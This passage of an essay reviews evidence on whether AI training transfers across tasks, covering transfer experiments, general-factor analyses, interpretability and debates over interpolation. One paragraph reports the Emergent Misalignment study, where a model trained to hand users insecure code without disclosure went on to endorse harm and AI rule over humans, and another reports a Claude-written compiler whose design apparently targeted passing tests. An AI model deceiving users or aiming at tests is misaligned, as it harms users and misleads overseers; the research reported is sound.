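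Whether the pipeline can cover most work depends on how much training in one environment improves performance on other tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy contains 100,000 kinds of task and that an environment costs a million dollars to build. If each environment brings only its own task up to standard, covering every task costs 100 billion dollars. If each also brings 49 related tasks up to standard, 2,000 environments are enough, at a cost of 2 billion dollars. A series of experiments has tested how much training on one task improves others.

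The cost of each environment matters just as much for tasks like the biologist's. If sorting the dots on one laboratory's slides is worth 5,000 dollars, nobody will pay a million dollars to automate it. The laboratory may also change its stain before the training is finished. The pipeline could cover such tasks only if AI systems learned to build the environments themselves, quickly and at very low cost. A model that could learn the task from a colleague's remark would not need an environment.

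Drexler describes advanced AI as a set of services, such as translation or engineering design, which includes the service of developing new services. In his view, the system that develops a capability need not be the one that ends up with it. The pipeline that develops these services may therefore be general even if an individual service, such as a translation program, is narrow.

But people still do much of the work of developing new skills. For example, they notice that the models are bad at spreadsheets, decide what a good spreadsheet looks like, and build the training environment, so the company's generality comes partly from its staff. If AI systems took over these steps, the pipeline would satisfy premise 1 without people, even if every model it produced were as narrow as a chess program.

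## Whether training on one task improves others

If training a model on bookkeeping also makes it better at preparing tax returns and booking travel, it would be odd to call what it learned a narrow skill. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments that train a language model in one area and test it in others.

A *transfer ratio* makes their results easier to compare:

$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{\text{average gain on untrained tasks}}{\text{average gain on trained tasks}}$$

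If training adds 20 points on the tasks a model was trained on and 5 points on other tasks, the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.25. If the model improves on the trained tasks and gets worse at the others, the ratio is negative.

The collection-of-skills view predicts a ratio near zero, except on tasks very similar to the trained ones. The rival view, that a model has a general ability which practice on any demanding task strengthens, predicts a clearly positive ratio that falls only slowly as the tasks become less alike. Neither side has committed to a number, so both might claim a ratio of 0.2 as support.

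The ratio is also easy to distort. If questions from the "untrained" tests have leaked into the training data, the model can improve on those tests by memorizing answers. Score ceilings can also raise or lower the ratio. A model that already scores 95% on the trained tasks can gain at most 5 points there, so any gain elsewhere looks large by comparison. If the model is instead near the ceiling on the untrained tasks, it has little room to improve on them, even if its training does transfer.

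Answer formats cause a less obvious error. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on each of two tests, but writes half of those answers in a form the scoring program can't read, so it scores 30% on both. Training on the first test teaches it to write its answers in a readable form and to answer another 10% of that test's questions. It now scores 70% on the first test and 60% on the second. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 30/40, or 0.75, although the model has learned nothing about the subject of the second test.

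### Mathematics, programming and puzzles

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. They used 16 tests covering mathematics, programming, and subjects that need more background knowledge, such as medicine, law and finance. After the training, the models scored on average 2.87 points higher in the domains they were trained on and 3.19 points lower in others.

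The models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domain they were trained on. Three lost more than 23 points elsewhere, and without them the average change outside the trained domains would be a small gain. One of the three is the 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero, the model trained on programming exercises it had written itself. It gained 30.12 points in programming and lost 23.31 in other domains.

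Its gain in programming may come mostly from learning the required answer format. Hu and colleagues report that training multiplied the model's odds of solving a programming problem by about 22. If we treat all the programming problems as one test, a 30-point gain multiplies the odds by about 22 only if the score rises from about 2% to 32% or from about 68% to 98%. A model of this size could hardly score 98% on tests that include hard competition problems, so it almost certainly started at about 2%. But "Absolute Zero" reports a score of 56.6% for the same starting model on its own programming tests. The model probably could already program but failed to answer in the format the new tests required.

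Because open models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three of their own from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same settings. Each was trained on 40,000 problems in either mathematics, programming, or knowledge-intensive subjects. None improved significantly outside its own domain overall. The mathematics model gained 3.13 points inside its domain and lost 1.81 outside, so the ratio of outside to inside gains was −0.58. When they repeated the mathematics training, the ratio was −0.32 with a different training algorithm and 0.22 with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Hu and colleagues regard these runs as consistent because the gap between inside and outside gains was about 5 points each time. But the Llama model improved significantly outside mathematics, so the choice of starting model can determine whether other skills rise or fall.

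The results also depended on which domains they paired. Training on mathematics helped with programming but lowered scores in the knowledge-intensive subjects. Training on those subjects helped with mathematics but, oddly, lowered scores in the subjects themselves. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between domains whose reasoning follows similar steps, and that medicine and law share too little with each other, or with algebra, for this to happen.

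Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used two versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B. The base version had only been through pretraining, while its developer had also fine-tuned the "instruct" version to follow instructions. They trained each version on mathematics, logic puzzles or programming and tested it in all three. Their scores give these ratios:

| Version | Trained on | Gain in that domain | Average gain in the other two | Transfer ratio |
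|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Mathematics | 25.0 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| Base | Puzzles | 52.9 | 5.4 | 0.10 |
| Base | Programming | 6.5 | 5.1 | 0.78 |
| Instruct | Mathematics | 15.4 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Instruct | Puzzles | 39.1 | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| Instruct | Programming | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.82 |

Training on programming seems to transfer best, but mainly because the models had little left to gain at programming itself. The instruct version solved 83% of the problems on one of the two programming tests before training. Some gains are also tiny in absolute terms. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, training on programming raised the instruct version's score from 13.33% to 16.67%, which is one more problem.

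In the base version, much of the apparent transfer comes from a single test of logic puzzles called Zebra. Programming practice raised the base version's Zebra score from 0.27% to 31.24%, but raised the instruct version's only from 31.50% to 32.14%. The base version more likely learned to present its answers properly, which the instruct version could already do, than to solve the puzzles. If programming practice had taught puzzle-solving, the instruct version would probably have improved more too. Programming practice lowered the base version's average scores in mathematics and on the remaining puzzles.

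Li and colleagues also show that these scores can depend heavily on the standard text placed around each question. They trained the instruct version on one type of puzzle, always with the same standard text. The trained model then scored 73.2% on a mathematics test when the questions had that text around them, but 1.8% when they had a different standard text.

A larger model gave more encouraging results. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning added about 26 points in mathematics, 21 points on other reasoning tests, and 8 points on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The last two gains were 0.80 and 0.29 times the gain in mathematics. Supervised training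 on long solutions added 22 points in mathematics but lowered scores on the tests that need little reasoning by more than 24 points.

Most of the transfer to other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Both supervised models scored nearly 70% on it, so almost any fine-tuning seems to have fixed whatever was limiting the base model's score. Without this test, the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.36, which is still higher than in any of Hu and colleagues' controlled runs. Model size may explain the difference, but Hu and colleagues' main starting model had also already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it had less to learn about how to set out an answer.

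Huan and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between the two training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own answers, so training mostly changes how often it gives answers it might have given anyway. Supervised training shifts it towards another model's way of writing. The models' internal activity and next-token probabilities both changed less after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. These smaller changes explain why the model kept its other abilities, but not why some of them improved.

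### One practice environment or hundreds

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on tasks in which an agent has to take many steps and react to what happens. They trained it in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were a web shop, a household, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. In their preliminary experiments, the model got worse in the other environments as it improved in the one it was trained in.

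The size of the effect did not depend on how similar the environments looked. Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for the laboratory than training in the household did, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar handling of objects. Liu and colleagues found that transfer was best from environments that required long plans and gave the agent a lot of information to sift through. Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, but the team also tested the effect of extra information directly. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions the agent received in training improved its performance in other environments.

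Even the software around a model can limit transfer. An agent's "harness" is the program that connects the model to its tools. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a model that gained 13.5 points with the harness it had practised with, but only 3.3 and 4.6 points with two others, or 0.29 times as much on average. However, the model started with much lower scores on the other harnesses. Relative to its starting scores, it improved by 42% with the familiar harness and by 29% and 38% with the others. Transfer therefore looks poor when measured in points but good when measured in percentages, and we can't determine from the data which measure is right.

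Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 small environments with tasks such as sorting numbers, solving Sudokus and integrating functions. Each environment generates as many problems as needed and makes them harder once the model gets 90% right. They set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each model did better on the 50 unfamiliar environments when it had trained on more of the others. Since a single environment can supply unlimited problems, the improvement must come from variety rather than the amount of data.

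Training on all 400 environments also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training added only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing. The comparison somewhat favored the environments, because the model had already stopped improving on its original training problems. Still, it is striking that artificial exercises such as sorting lists helped more than problems that covered mathematics, programming and logic directly.

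The collection-of-skills view is consistent with this result. On Thane Ruthenis's map of problems, the nearest of 256 training points is, on average, closer to a random new problem than the nearest of four, so a model trained on more points will do better on new problems even if the neighbourhood of each skill is small. The two views differ about problems far from every training point, and a test on 50 puzzles from the same source as the training puzzles is weak evidence about those.

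Variety in training also helped in other experiments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents coped much better with new environments after training in several. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) found that training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments transferred better to mathematics than training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a simulated robot's policy got worse at handling unfamiliar objects after practising one task, but got better at it when trained on enough different tasks with a suitable algorithm.

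Adding more environments may bring diminishing returns. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained agents in 50, 75 and 85 environments and found that the second increase helped less than the first. This is weak evidence, since the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. Price matters too. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) calculates that a billion dollars would buy 100,000 environments at 10,000 dollars each. The earlier illustration used a much higher price of a million dollars each.

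Training on combined environments can help more than training on the same environments separately. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) chained environments so that the result of one operation became the input of the next. Training on these chains raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average on unfamiliar reasoning tests from 48.2 to 51.3, while the same amount of training on the separate environments raised it only to 48.8. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on jobs of at most 14 steps that involved several environments. The agents also improved on combinations that were not in their training, and two of the three models improved steadily on jobs of up to 28 steps. Practice on some combinations should not have helped with others if the models had learned each job as a separate skill.

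The most ambitious test of how far gains transfer trained a model on office work and tested it on programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on 40 similar tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. It also gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, and 2.8 points on a test of command-line work. The ratio of the average gain on these two tests to the gain on the similar tasks is 0.25, and for all five outside tests it is 0.31.

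These ratios are very imprecise, because a rise of 17.5 points on 40 tasks is only seven more tasks. The software repair result is more reliable, because the test has 731 tasks and the trained model solved about 42 more of them. Mehta and colleagues also found that the model ran a formal test of its repair in 73.3% of attempts after training, up from 37.5% before. It repeated lookups less often, and its average repair shrank from 416 added lines to 112. Checking one's work is as useful in programming as in bookkeeping, and nobody specifically rewarded the model for testing software.

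However, reinforcement learning may not have caused the gains. Before it began, the model had imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, and it may have picked up careful habits from those. There was only one training run, and Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, a company that builds such environments. Their earlier paper, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, reports similar results for a simulated customer-support department, where scores rose by 11.4 points on new tasks in that environment and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests. *Rufus-Air* (2026) provides independent support, reporting that practice with artificial databases raised scores on two outside agent tests by 7.8 and 9.8 points without harming the model's mathematics or programming.

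### New abilities or old ones

When training on one task improves another, the model may have learned something new, or training may have brought out something it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, argues that RLVR mostly brings out old abilities. The argument relies on giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

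$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 5% of the time. After training, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, training has raised its score from 5% to 50%. But with 256 attempts, the base model solves practically everything, while the trained model still solves half. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, trained models likewise did better with few attempts, and base models overtook them with many. The base models already produced the trained models' solutions with some probability. Training had made good solutions more frequent, but had often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions could add new ways of reasoning.

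A model given many attempts can also find the right answer by guessing. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in one popular competition, 256 random guesses will include it about 23% of the time. A high score with 256 attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems by reasoning. This objection applies less to programming, where a random guess will hardly ever pass a set of tests.

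Others report that reinforcement learning does add abilities if it lasts long enough or follows a curriculum. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can also add abilities.

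Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a cleaner case in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that a model could not have seen them in pretraining. They first taught a model what each function does, then rewarded it for working out the result of applying two in a row. The model learned to do this and could then handle longer chains. It could also combine steps in a different task if it already knew the individual steps. The new ability combines skills the model already had, as most new human abilities do.

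Both sides may be right, but about different tasks. Pretraining data includes so much mathematics and programming that a short period of further training can bring out skills the model already has. This would explain why, in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model supplying the rewards, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The chat training is unlikely to have taught the model algebra. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), likewise finds strong transfer in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, and very little in abstract logic, which is rarer.

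What a model learns between pretraining and reinforcement learning also affects how well it generalizes. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models that first imitated either varied or similar solutions and then went through the same reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem, the model trained on varied solutions led by 16.9 points on types of task missing from those examples. Reinforcement learning did not remove the difference, even though it included those tasks.

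If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, it is misleading to say that developers add skills one at a time by rewarding each one. Rewarding a modest number of tasks would make a much broader range of knowledge usable, but the model's training text would still limit what it could do. Critics should then worry less about the number of rewarded tasks and more about tasks that hardly anyone has written about.

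A position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tested models by asking them to carry out algorithms in esoteric programming languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles and rarely use. The models did poorly, and the paper concludes that their reasoning is too closely tied to their training data. Contrary to what many critics of reward would expect, it proposes that models learn to reason by reinforcement learning from the very beginning, starting with simple artificial tasks, and keep their factual knowledge in a separate memory.

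The test shows that models that write good Python do not automatically write good programs in an obscure language. But an experienced programmer might also fail at first, because she doesn't know the notation. One could separate weak reasoning from missing knowledge by giving her and the model the same manual and practice time, then comparing how fast they improve.

### Scores that rise together

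Comparing many models at once gives a different kind of evidence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, g. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests were also positively correlated, and that a general factor accounted for much of the variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

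The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern to place models on a single scale. Its Capabilities Index assigns one number to each model's capability and another to each test's difficulty, and predicts scores from the gap between them. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch also looked for differences between models that a single number misses. The largest separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others, since they were relatively strong at agentic tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

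A general factor does not prove that there is one general ability, because separate skills can also produce one. Suppose every AI system consists of three unconnected programs, for chess, translation and bookkeeping, and the quality of each depends only on the money spent on it. One company spends one million dollars on each program, another spends two million, and a third spends four million. All three scores rise together, so a single factor explains all the differences in scores between the companies. But improving one company's chess program does nothing for its translations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about people over a century ago. He showed that a general factor appears if each test draws on a different random sample of many small, independent abilities, because the samples overlap.

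AI developers behave somewhat like these companies. They usually train a new model with more computing power, more text and more practice environments than the last one, and they check it on all the well-known tests before release. The common factor may therefore measure how much effort went into a model. What Epoch calls Claudiness fits this explanation, because it seems to come from a company prioritizing some skills over others. It would also fit a general ability, since people of equal general intelligence have different strengths.

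Transfer experiments avoid this difficulty by changing only one thing. If a general ability explains the common factor, one might expect practice in one domain to raise scores in every domain. In most of the controlled experiments, such practice raises some scores a little and lowers others.

Low transfer between tasks may not mean that models lack general ability, because people often show little transfer too. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that this helped surprisingly little with other shapes and sizes. Later studies of memory training found that people get better at the exercises and at very similar ones, but their reasoning hardly improves. Human transfer ratios are therefore often close to zero, even though human test scores have a strong general factor. A person's intelligence is general because she can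 learn the next task quickly, whether or not the last one helped, so few would infer from these results that people are collections of narrow skills.

This suggests measuring whether practice makes a model a better learner. *LatentGym* (2026) comes close to this. It gives a model a series of related games that share a hidden regularity, which the model can use in later games if it works it out early. Models that had practised in three such environments earned 14% more in total than the untrained model in a fourth, unseen environment. Some of this gain may be ordinary transfer, with the trained models playing better from the first game onwards, but they also earned more in the final game.

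### Shared parts and separate parts

Test scores don't show whether a model uses the same internal machinery for different tasks, so some researchers examine its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic, traced a Claude model's calculations and found a component that helps add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active when the model worked out 36 + 59, and also in texts with no visible sum, such as a citation where the model had to predict the year from the journal's volume number. The model used the same component in these different tasks instead of learning that part of addition separately for each.

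That part is very narrow, however. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For example, one group of neurons responds when a number lies in a certain range, and another when the result should have a certain remainder. Their combined effect usually favours the right answer. Nothing in these models resembles the method children learn at school. So even a skill as uniform as addition can be made up of smaller ones, which are also used in many other tasks. This structure is neither one general mechanism nor a set of separate programs.

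In *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to make small, specialised models out of large general ones. They found that skills often can't be deleted separately like apps, because they aren't confined to distinct sets of components. Removing the components that seemed irrelevant to a skill tended to damage it, and keeping it intact meant keeping some other skills too. With an additional training step, they could concentrate the wanted skill in fewer components while the model unlearned the rest.

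They also trained small networks on an artificial task in which difficult skills build on easier ones. Networks that practised the whole range learned the difficult skills much faster than networks that practised only the difficult ones. This is hard to explain if each skill develops separately. But the experimenters designed the task so that its skills depended on each other, and it is not yet known how often skills such as bookkeeping and chess depend on each other.

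Narrow training can also have broad effects on behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending harmful acts or declaring that AI should rule over humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The first model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant who would deceive a user, and applied it outside programming.

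If the model were a collection of separate skills, a change to its programming should not have affected its conversation, so something in the model connects the two. But the change that spread was in disposition, and the model did not become more capable at anything. Mehta and colleagues' model seems to have carried a habit of checking its work from office tasks to software, and that habit may also be a disposition. Such habits could spread easily while the knowledge needed for each job does not, just as a careful accountant who retrains as a nurse is still careful but has to learn how to find a vein.

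## What interpolation means, and whether AI systems go beyond it

Even if a model's skills share parts, it may be able to use them only on tasks that resemble its training data. Critics often say that language models "interpolate", meaning that they fill the gaps between known cases. In February 2024, Chollet called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought they worked by memorisation and interpolation, which could be very useful for automating known tasks as long as nothing new came up. Later that year, according to the forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, he held that language models would never do the work of AI researchers, however large they became.

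Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the method of pretraining a language model on general text and then fine-tuning it, made a more detailed case in a 2026 interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* He uses a model to type about 90% of his code. He thinks models are good at combining known things, and that there are so many ways to do this that nobody knows the limits yet. But his research often goes beyond what anyone has written about, and when it does, he sees a model go from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid" several times a day. When he asks for a new kind of design, he gets one that looks a bit like an existing design, which is usually what he wants to get away from.

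Howard compares this to fitting a curve to points on a graph. The curve may follow the points closely and then veer off wildly beyond them. He thinks language models do the same in many more dimensions.

### A compiler written by Claude

Howard's main example is a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes giving this job to 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they wrote a compiler of 100,000 lines in another language, Rust. It can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Carlini called it a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access while working on it.

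Howard objects that Claude had seen compilers many times in its training data, most importantly LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools created by Chris Lattner. In Howard's view, rewriting such a compiler in Rust is an interpolation between compilers and Rust programs. He also says that Claude's compiler repeats a design choice that Lattner now considers a mistake and that nobody else had copied.

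Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, largely agrees about the facts. He thinks Claude translated large parts of LLVM and of GCC, another well-known compiler, into Rust, and sees nothing novel in the result. But he calls it a milestone because the agents kept a large system coherent across many parts. He finds it ridiculous to criticise the agents for learning from earlier compilers, since he learned from GCC when he built his own compiler.

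Carlini's account makes it hard to believe Howard's claim that Claude did nothing but translate. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback to guide the agents, which often broke old features late in the project while adding new ones. He had also tried earlier models on the task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large project. Those models were presumably trained on LLVM and GCC too, so exposure to the code doesn't explain why only the latest model succeeded.

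It also doesn't explain one of the failures. To start Linux on some processors, a compiler must produce a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes, so their compiler uses GCC for this step. But GCC's source code was also in the training data. If Claude only had to translate what it had seen, this step should have been as easy as the others.

Lattner's simpler explanation for the compiler's weaknesses is that several of its design choices seem to aim at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. Reports from users appear to confirm that it does less well on programs outside the tests. The cause is a narrow evaluation criterion, which would affect any kind of learner, including a student who prepares only from past exam papers.

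Whether Howard is right about language models in general depends on what "interpolation" means. It could mean that a new case lies inside the region spanned by the training examples, lies near some of them on a smooth curve or surface, or recombines parts the model has already learned.

### Inside the region of the training data

Suppose a program has seen the sizes of ten houses picked at random, and someone picks an eleventh. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. The new house therefore falls outside the range of the others with probability 2/11 and inside it with probability 9/11, or about 82%. Now suppose that the program describes each house by 100 independent features. The probability that the new house falls within the range on every feature is

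$$\left(\frac{9}{11}\right)^{100}\approx 0.000000002,$$

or about two in a billion. There is nothing odd about the new house. With 100 features and only ten houses for comparison, almost any house will be extreme in some way.

More data helps a lot here, since 290 houses would raise the probability to about one half. But falling within every range is a loose test. Suppose the program was trained on only a small cheap house and a large expensive one. A small expensive house falls within both ranges, yet no mixture of the first two resembles it. Mathematicians therefore usually define interpolation with the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

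Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show how rarely a new case meets this stricter test. They cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, compared with the 290 houses that gave an even chance of falling within all the ranges. (The theorem concerns the limit as d grows, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

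Balestriero and colleagues then checked real images. They used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers, kept a random selection of those numbers, and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images, the share was 90% when they kept 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Image classifiers work well on such test images, so they must be extrapolating nearly all the time. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a new case lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will handle it correctly.

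*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already reached the same conclusion from the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume.

Critics of language models can't mean interpolation in this sense, because it would make their claim false for almost every input. They could reply that most new inputs lie only slightly outside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) partly supports this. It reports that all test images in its experiments fell outside the hull, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". A photograph of an unfamiliar cat may be just outside the hull of a million animal pictures, while an X-ray is far outside it. The question is then how far outside the hull a model can go, and answering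 it requires a way to measure distance.

Howard's comparison with a curve on a graph is also less reliable in high dimensions than it looks. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain functions of very many variables, where some variables matter much more than others. With one variable, the error inside the region of the data can shrink exponentially as the approximation becomes more detailed, but a method that is also stable outside the region must converge much more slowly. With infinitely many variables, the error already shrinks at the slower type of rate inside the region, so requiring stability outside it slows convergence less. This refutes the general idea that curve fitting must fail beyond the data. However, nobody has shown that writing a program or a proof is a function of this kind, so language models may still behave as Howard describes.

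### Between known cases on a curve

Whether one case lies "between" others depends on how a system represents them. If a program has seen the times 23:30, 23:50, 00:10 and 00:30, and stores each as the number of minutes since midnight, its examples are 1410, 1430, 10 and 30. Midnight is 0, which is outside that range, while noon is 720, which is inside it. If the program instead stores the times as positions on a 24-hour clock face, midnight lies between two neighbouring examples, and noon is on the opposite side from all of them. The change in representation turns midnight from a case of extrapolation into one of interpolation, and does the reverse for noon.

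The clock face also shows why the results about hulls don't settle the matter. An average of two points on the rim always falls inside the rim, so a new point on the rim is never in the hull of the others, even if it lies halfway along the rim between two of them. Balestriero and colleagues likewise found in simulated data that, even when all the points lay on a single curve, the number needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through.

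A neural network learns its own representation. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises faces. It receives a photograph as 145,200 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and reduces it to 128. Training moves photographs of the same person closer together in this smaller space and those of different people further apart. Photographs of someone in profile and from the front therefore end up near each other, even though their pixels have little in common. After training on 200 million photographs of 8 million people, the network could also recognise people it had not been trained on.

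Hasson and colleagues show the limits of such fitting with a much simpler network. They trained it on 10,000 points of a sine wave, a regular up-and-down curve, for values of x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that interval almost perfectly but failed outside it, as Howard's comparison suggests. They then trained the same network on an irregular curve that no simple formula describes, with x from −15 to 15, and it did well across the whole interval. In their view, a learner with enough varied experience hardly ever needs to extrapolate, because few of the situations it meets lie outside that experience.

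Hasson and colleagues think brains work like this too. A cubic millimetre of the brain's cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections, and they argue that experience adjusts these to fit the world without the brain having to find the rules behind it. For instance, people are worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they have rarely seen. They expect a network trained only on Western faces to have the same trouble with East Asian ones.

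If they are right, people interpolate too, so saying that a language model interpolates is not a criticism. But their evidence is mainly similarities in behaviour and simulations of simple curves, and they acknowledge that networks of this type still fell short on some higher-level tasks. Their sine wave example shows what these networks may have lacked. A person who recognises the wave can continue it past the edge of the paper because she has understood the rule. A modern language model can also do this, by naming the curve and writing down its formula. However, it has read about sine waves many times, so this doesn't show whether it could find a rule that nobody has described.

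### Recombining known parts

Howard mostly uses "interpolation" to mean recombining. He says Claude's compiler shows "compositional creativity" at most, and suspects that even Margaret Boden, a philosopher who distinguished several kinds of creativity, would be shocked at how far such creativity can go when a system can combine all of human knowledge.

Recombining familiar parts can lead far from the original examples. A child learning to add in columns needs to know the sum of any two digits, with or without a carried one, which makes 200 cases. She can then add two 50-digit numbers that nobody has added before. Every step is familiar, but the problem as a whole may be far outside the range of what she has practised. It is therefore misleading to use the same word for recombining parts and for staying within the range of the data.

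In an online discussion of Howard's interview, one commenter argued that human discoveries are mostly recombinations too. On this view, a hard problem typically needs three to five existing ideas, which would explain why several groups often solve a problem at almost the same time, shortly after someone publishes the last missing idea. Recombining can still be very hard. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five ideas out of 1,000, and almost all of them are useless, so finding the right five takes more than filling a gap.

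Another commenter raised a more serious objection, which also applies to Thane Ruthenis's map of problems. If "inside the training distribution" covers everything people have written and every possible recombination of it, it is unclear what would be outside, and critics can explain a model's failures only after they happen.

The same commenter explains Howard's experience differently. He thinks a model fails at research mostly because it lacks information the researcher has, such as what she is trying to do and which approaches have already failed. He says that models do much better when he writes this down at length. One could test this by giving a model a full account of a new project, without hints about the solution. If Howard is right, the account should help little, because the project is still unlike anything in the training data. So far both sides have only anecdotes, and Howard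 is less strict than the slogan, since he also says that models can go beyond their data but won't do it well.

A third commenter doubted that anyone could have extrapolated microchips from what people knew 30,000 years ago. People developed language, science and industry from almost nothing, but they did it in many steps. They tried things, kept what worked and built on it, so each generation had examples that the previous one lacked. If language models fall behind people here, it may be because they retain too little of what they find out, as Sutton and Javed would expect, and not because they cannot take the individual steps.

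### Changing a familiar problem

One way to test the claim about interpolation is to take a familiar problem and change features that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it.

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of coloured blocks by picking them up and putting them down. Researchers disguised it by replacing the usual words with unrelated ones, so that one object might "feast" another, or with random strings of letters and digits. The same sequence of moves still solves it. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reported in 2024 that language models did badly at the ordinary puzzle and that even the largest solved almost none of the disguised ones. This suggested that the models relied on familiar wording.

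The post's author also pointed out a flaw in the test. Nobody uses "feast" this way, and people would find the version with random strings nearly incomprehensible too, so some of the drop may have come from the confusing notation. The author later reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had done much better on both versions, and took this as significant evidence that language models are capable of general reasoning. A weakness that seemed fundamental shrank considerably within months, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a single generation of models.

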